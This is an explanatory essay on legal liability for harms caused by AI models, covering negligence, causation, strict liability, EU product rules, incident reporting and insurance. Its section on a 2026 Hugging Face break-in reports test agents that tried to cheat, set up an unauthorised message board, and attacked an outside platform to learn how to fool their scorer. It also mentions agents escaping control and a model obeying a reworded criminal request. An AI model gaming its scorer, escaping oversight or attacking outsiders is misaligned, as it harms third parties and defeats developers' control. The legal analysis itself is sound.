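When faulty software injures somebody, the victim usually sues for negligence, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018). The victim has to prove that the company owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that harm of this kind was foreseeable.

American courts generally impose a duty on anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm, so a patient who got sicker while waiting for an operation has a reasonable chance of showing that a duty existed. Courts are much less willing to compensate strangers for purely financial losses. If the model proved good at moving share prices, investors who lost money in a resulting crash might have no claim. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) proposes that courts extend the duty to economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves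 much as a serious human wrongdoer would.

A court can decide whether the company breached its duty by comparing the burden of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), after a barge broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. The owner was careless if the burden of keeping someone aboard (B) was less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L), or B < P × L.

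Suppose an attack using the coding model would cost its victims $2 billion and, without controls, would have a 2% chance of happening each year.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Chance of an attack | Expected loss avoided | Negligent to leave it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and filters | $15 million | Falls from 2% to 0.5% | $30 million | Yes |
| Staff also review every suspicious request | $25 million | Falls from 0.5% to 0.1% | $8 million | No |

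If the company had the checks and filters but a criminal got past them, the hospital would probably lose its case.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes a version of the test that weighs foreseeable risk against a product's expected usefulness. Developers can then argue that the benefits of AI agents outweigh even large risks. The paper warns against letting them predict the benefits confidently while claiming that nobody could have predicted the harm. A court can avoid most of this problem by looking at one precaution at a time, because it then only has to ask what that precaution would have cost and achieved.

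Foreseeability depends on what a reasonable developer could have known beforehand. After Claude Mythos Preview, that includes the ability of strong coding models to hack. Courts usually require only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, so a developer could not avoid liability by showing that it had expected its model to be less capable at hacking.

Causation is harder to prove. The hospital must show that the break-in probably would not have happened without the company's carelessness. Suppose careful controls would have kept the criminal off the model, and that the break-in had a 50% chance of success with the model but only 20% with other tools. Then 30 of every 50 successful break-ins needed the model, so there is a 60% chance that this one did, and the hospital recovers its whole loss. If other tools had offered a 30% chance, the chance that this break-in needed the model would be 40%,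 and the hospital would get nothing.

*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) compares this difficulty with medical malpractice, where nobody can be sure how a patient would have responded to better treatment. It argues that courts can adapt the solutions they already use. Some courts compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery, and a similar rule would give the hospital 40% of its loss in the second case.

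The company would also argue that the criminal's free choice broke the chain of causation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would accept this defence only if the criminal used sophisticated means to defeat the model's safeguards, since otherwise a developer could install weak ones and blame whoever got past them. American courts often reach a similar result by asking whether the risk of such a crime was what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken front-door lock can be liable when an intruder attacks a tenant.

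### Software that has no intentions

Laws that require proof of intention are hard to apply when an AI agent does something that no person wanted. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose two solutions. A court could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it could ignore intention and ask whether the people who designed, trained and used the program took reasonable care. Ayres and Balkin also argue that a business shouldn't be able to lower its duties by replacing an employee with an AI agent.

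Ayres and Balkin base their argument on why the law considers intention. In *Counterman*, the case about threatening messages, the Supreme Court required proof of the speaker's state of mind partly so that fear of prosecution would not discourage lawful speech. An AI program has no liberty to protect, and fear can't stop it from speaking. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for a politician, Ayres and Balkin would therefore ask whether its makers were careless, much as a court does with a badly designed product, rather than whether the chatbot knew the claim was false.

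This is a good basis for compensation but a worse one for punishment. The threat of punishment can deter a program's engineers but not the program itself. Ayres and Balkin would hold a program's makers to a standard of reasonable care even where a human actor would be liable only for acting recklessly or purposely. If legislators applied that standard to serious crimes, an engineer could go to prison for an honest mistake.

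### Strict liability for dangerous activities

Under strict liability, the hospital would not have to prove that the company was careless. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of a neighbour's pet tiger that bites off your hand. The neighbour has to pay even if the cage was good. American courts apply the same rule to blasting and other "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and create large risks even when people are careful.

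Weil, a law professor, thinks courts could treat training and deploying unpredictable, uncontrollable AI systems in the same way. He suggests in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that state legislatures could instead tell courts to do so.

His main reason, in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), is that developers create risks for other people and should bear the cost. He also argues that strict liability encourages companies to invent new safety measures, while negligence only requires established ones. Suppose the coding company could spend $3 million developing a new filter that prevents as much harm as the $25 million staff review. A court would be unlikely to find the company negligent for failing to invent the filter. But if the company had to pay for every attack, developing the filter would save it an expected $8 million.

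The existing doctrine covers uncommon activities, so courts would have to stretch it to cover coding models, which millions of people use. Strict liability may also fail to cover harm from the most surprising abilities. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) argues that foreseeability is as important here as in negligence, because strict liability falls on people who create a danger they can control. In the English case *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), a tannery's spilled solvent seeped into a borehole more than a mile away. The House of Lords held that even strict liability required a foreseeable kind of damage, so the tannery didn't have to pay.

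Ramakrishnan prefers negligence because it accounts better for benefits the developer doesn't receive. Suppose the coding model is worth $5 billion a year to society, the company earns $1 billion of that, and $1.5 billion of harm would occur however careful the company was. Under strict liability, the company would lose money and withdraw a model that does more good than harm. Weil replies that governments should subsidise the benefits directly instead of letting developers pass their risks on to others. That would work if officials could measure the benefits, but it is very hard to estimate the value of repairing a flaw before anyone exploits it.

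### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026, and member states have until then to write it into national law. It replaces a 1985 directive and expressly counts software as a product, whether customers download it or use it over the internet. It doesn't cover free and open-source software that a developer supplies outside commercial activity.

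A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people can reasonably expect or that the law requires. Courts must also consider the effect of any ability the product has to learn or acquire new features after sale. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

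Only individuals can claim, and mainly for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of data that they don't use professionally. A patient hurt by a cancelled operation could therefore sue the coding company under the directive, but the hospital could not use it to recover the cost of rebuilding its network.

The patient would have to show that the model was defective. The company would reply that a kitchen knife isn't defective just because somebody can stab people with it. The patient could reasonably answer that the public expects a widely sold model to refuse to attack a hospital, and this one complied when the criminal reworded the request. Courts have yet to decide such a case. Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability isn't reduced when a third party's act contributed to the damage, so the company couldn't simply blame the criminal.

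The company could also try the state-of-knowledge defence. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge when it released the product or while it still controlled the product. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the similar defence in the old directive as referring to the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the manufacturer knew.

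| What happened | Would the defence work? |
|---|---|
| The test team found the hacking ability before release | No |
| The company never tested for it | No, because other developers' tests would have revealed it |
| The ability appeared only with a prompting method that somebody published two months after release | Perhaps for the first two months, but not afterwards if the company still ran the model on its servers |
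| No existing method could have revealed the ability | Probably |

A company therefore gains no advantage under the defence by avoiding tests. Courts have disagreed about whether the defence covers known dangers that nobody can detect in a particular product. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions when doctors knew that some blood carried the virus but had no way to screen for it. The English High Court rejected the defence because the risk was known. A Dutch court had accepted it in 1999 for blood containing HIV that tests couldn't detect. Under the English approach, the coding company would be liable even if its best tests hadn't revealed the hacking ability, because strong coding models are known to carry that risk.

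### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented harm by AI agents so far happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the company launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. Mistakes in the test made some agents' tasks impossible. Many of those agents looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could communicate.

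About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. They recognised that this was outside their assigned tasks. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. They expected the scorer to check how they had reached their answers, but METR understands that OpenAI hadn't set up that check.

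Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Their data was also missing some relevant messages. The broad outline is well supported, but the finer counts are estimates.

KQED, a California broadcaster, said the agents were told by OpenAI to hack but "not told to leave the building". OpenAI knew about the capability and was measuring it, but did not want the agents' tendency to use it on an outsider. Ramakrishnan's proposal fits this case well. When a model behaves in a way closely analogous to a crime, he would let the victim's case go to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. That would help Hugging Face more than the hospital, because the coding model did what its user asked.

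Prosecutors would have more difficulty, because the American law against computer hacking generally requires intentional access. The Institute for Law & AI, whose commentary includes *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, thinks it is hard to determine whose intention counts when AI agents act by themselves. It wants prosecutors to test the existing law and Congress to extend it to developers who recklessly cause such break-ins.

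### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models behaved unpredictably and could carry out cyberattacks, removed their safeguards for testing, and ran them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It learned of the break-in only days later, when Hugging Face told it. According to the complaint, OpenAI has also admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

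The state argues that a company testing AI models that are strong hackers, with their safeguards off, should expect some of them to attack the wrong target. This doesn't require the state to show that OpenAI could have predicted an unauthorised message board or 700 cooperating agents.

California is suing OpenAI under its unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights the whole public shares. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court made companies pay towards removing lead paint hazards because they had promoted the paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. That may be one reason the state stresses what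 OpenAI knew in its complaint.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single the company out over a challenge that "every major AI lab" had identified (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He told Boone that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. The state, however, alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation by withholding details of other incidents (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026).

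Pusateri's point about other laboratories could hurt OpenAI as well as help it. If every major laboratory has identified the problem, OpenAI can hardly call it unforeseeable. It could still argue that it was as careful as its rivals, but American courts don't treat common practice as a complete defence to negligence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Hand held the tug owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

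### Reporting incidents

A duty to report places little burden on an innocent company, so legislators could apply one well before anybody gets hurt. California's SB 53 mostly applies one only after harm has occurred. It requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Theft of model weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or injury. A third category covers harm large enough to meet the act's definition of catastrophic risk. The fourth covers models that deceive their developers to get round controls, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

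According to the Institute for Law & AI, an agent that escapes a test and attacks another company will therefore often not count as a reportable incident. A California executive order has told officials to recommend a broader definition. The institute suggests requiring reports of listed events that anyone can observe, such as a model evading its developer's controls, whether or not they cause harm. It would also include near misses and cover all of a developer's models, since the internal model mainly responsible for the July attack may have used fewer than 10^26 operations. Companies would need reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they couldn't avoid reporting by not looking.

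In the EU, providers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. But legislators wrote the definition of "serious incident" for finished AI systems and didn't adapt it when they added rules for models. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. According to the institute, "property" here appears to mean physical objects. On that reading, the Hugging Face attack would not count, because it damaged computer systems but no physical objects.

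The European Commission's guidelines and the voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, are meant to close this gap by including serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds a court. It is also unclear whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally, partly because of its research exclusion. OpenAI's unreleased model caused most of the damage in July, but GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and OpenAI released that model to the public during the incident.

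OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. It did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a shared software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Neither law would require the coding company's test result to be reported as an incident, because the model attacked only a replica and did so on instructions.

### Losses larger than the company

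Liability influences a company only up to the amount it can pay. A 0.1% chance of a $100 billion loss is an expected loss of $100 million. If the company can pay only $10 billion before it goes bankrupt, its own expected loss is $10 million. A precaution that costs $40 million and halves the risk would save the public an expected $50 million but save the company only $5 million, so a company that considered only its own costs would not buy it.

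Weil would require developers to carry insurance that increases with their models' dangerous capabilities. If the coding company had to insure the whole $100 billion and paid a premium equal to the expected loss, halving the risk would cut the premium by $50 million, and the precaution would pay for itself. This assumes that insurers can recognise a good precaution and cover such a large loss. Weil accepts that a developer that can't get affordable cover, or raise enough capital to insure itself, couldn't deploy its model. Insurers would then have much the same power as a licensing authority.

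*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) uses nuclear power as a precedent. It proposes making developers strictly and exclusively liable for AI catastrophes, but only up to a limit, so that insurers would be willing to sell cover. Weil objects that the public would then bear the worst losses, and that engineers know how to make a reactor safe but not how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. He is right about the incentives, but insurers may not sell cover without a limit.

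His other answer is to charge developers for disasters that nearly happened. He imagines an AI system that deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial, causing each of them $100,000 of harm. If a jury found that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss would be $2 billion, so each victim would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation.

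That award is 200 times each victim's actual loss. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. Courts also usually require malice or recklessness, and Weil wants courts or legislators to change that. Even his $2 billion is too low if most dangerous deployments never produce a lawsuit. If only one in ten does, a developer pays $200 million on average for creating a $2 billion risk. Weil acknowledges that his approach works badly if catastrophes are likely to come without smaller warnings.

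### Harm that courts cannot repair or trace

Even a company with unlimited money can't bring back a dead patient or retrieve model weights that thousands of people have copied. Weil points out that after a large enough catastrophe, there might be no working courts to sue in. Insurance and near-miss damages help only by changing what developers do beforehand.

Some harms are also too indirect for courts to hold the developer liable. Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists built a biological weapon with a modified version of a model it had published. But if rivals learned from the published model and the increased competition made another company careless, no court would hold Meta responsible for that company's accident. Weil therefore accepts that governments may need to regulate published models directly. Published weights also make ordinary causation harder to prove, because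 there may be no record of which model a criminal used.

Like rules based on knowledge, liability can discourage testing, because the coding company's report would be the hospital's best evidence that the break-in was foreseeable. Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying because society relies on developers to discover the risks of their own models. Although he defends negligence law, he concludes that governments urgently need rules that apply before harm occurs, with officials or neutral experts checking that developers investigate those risks properly.
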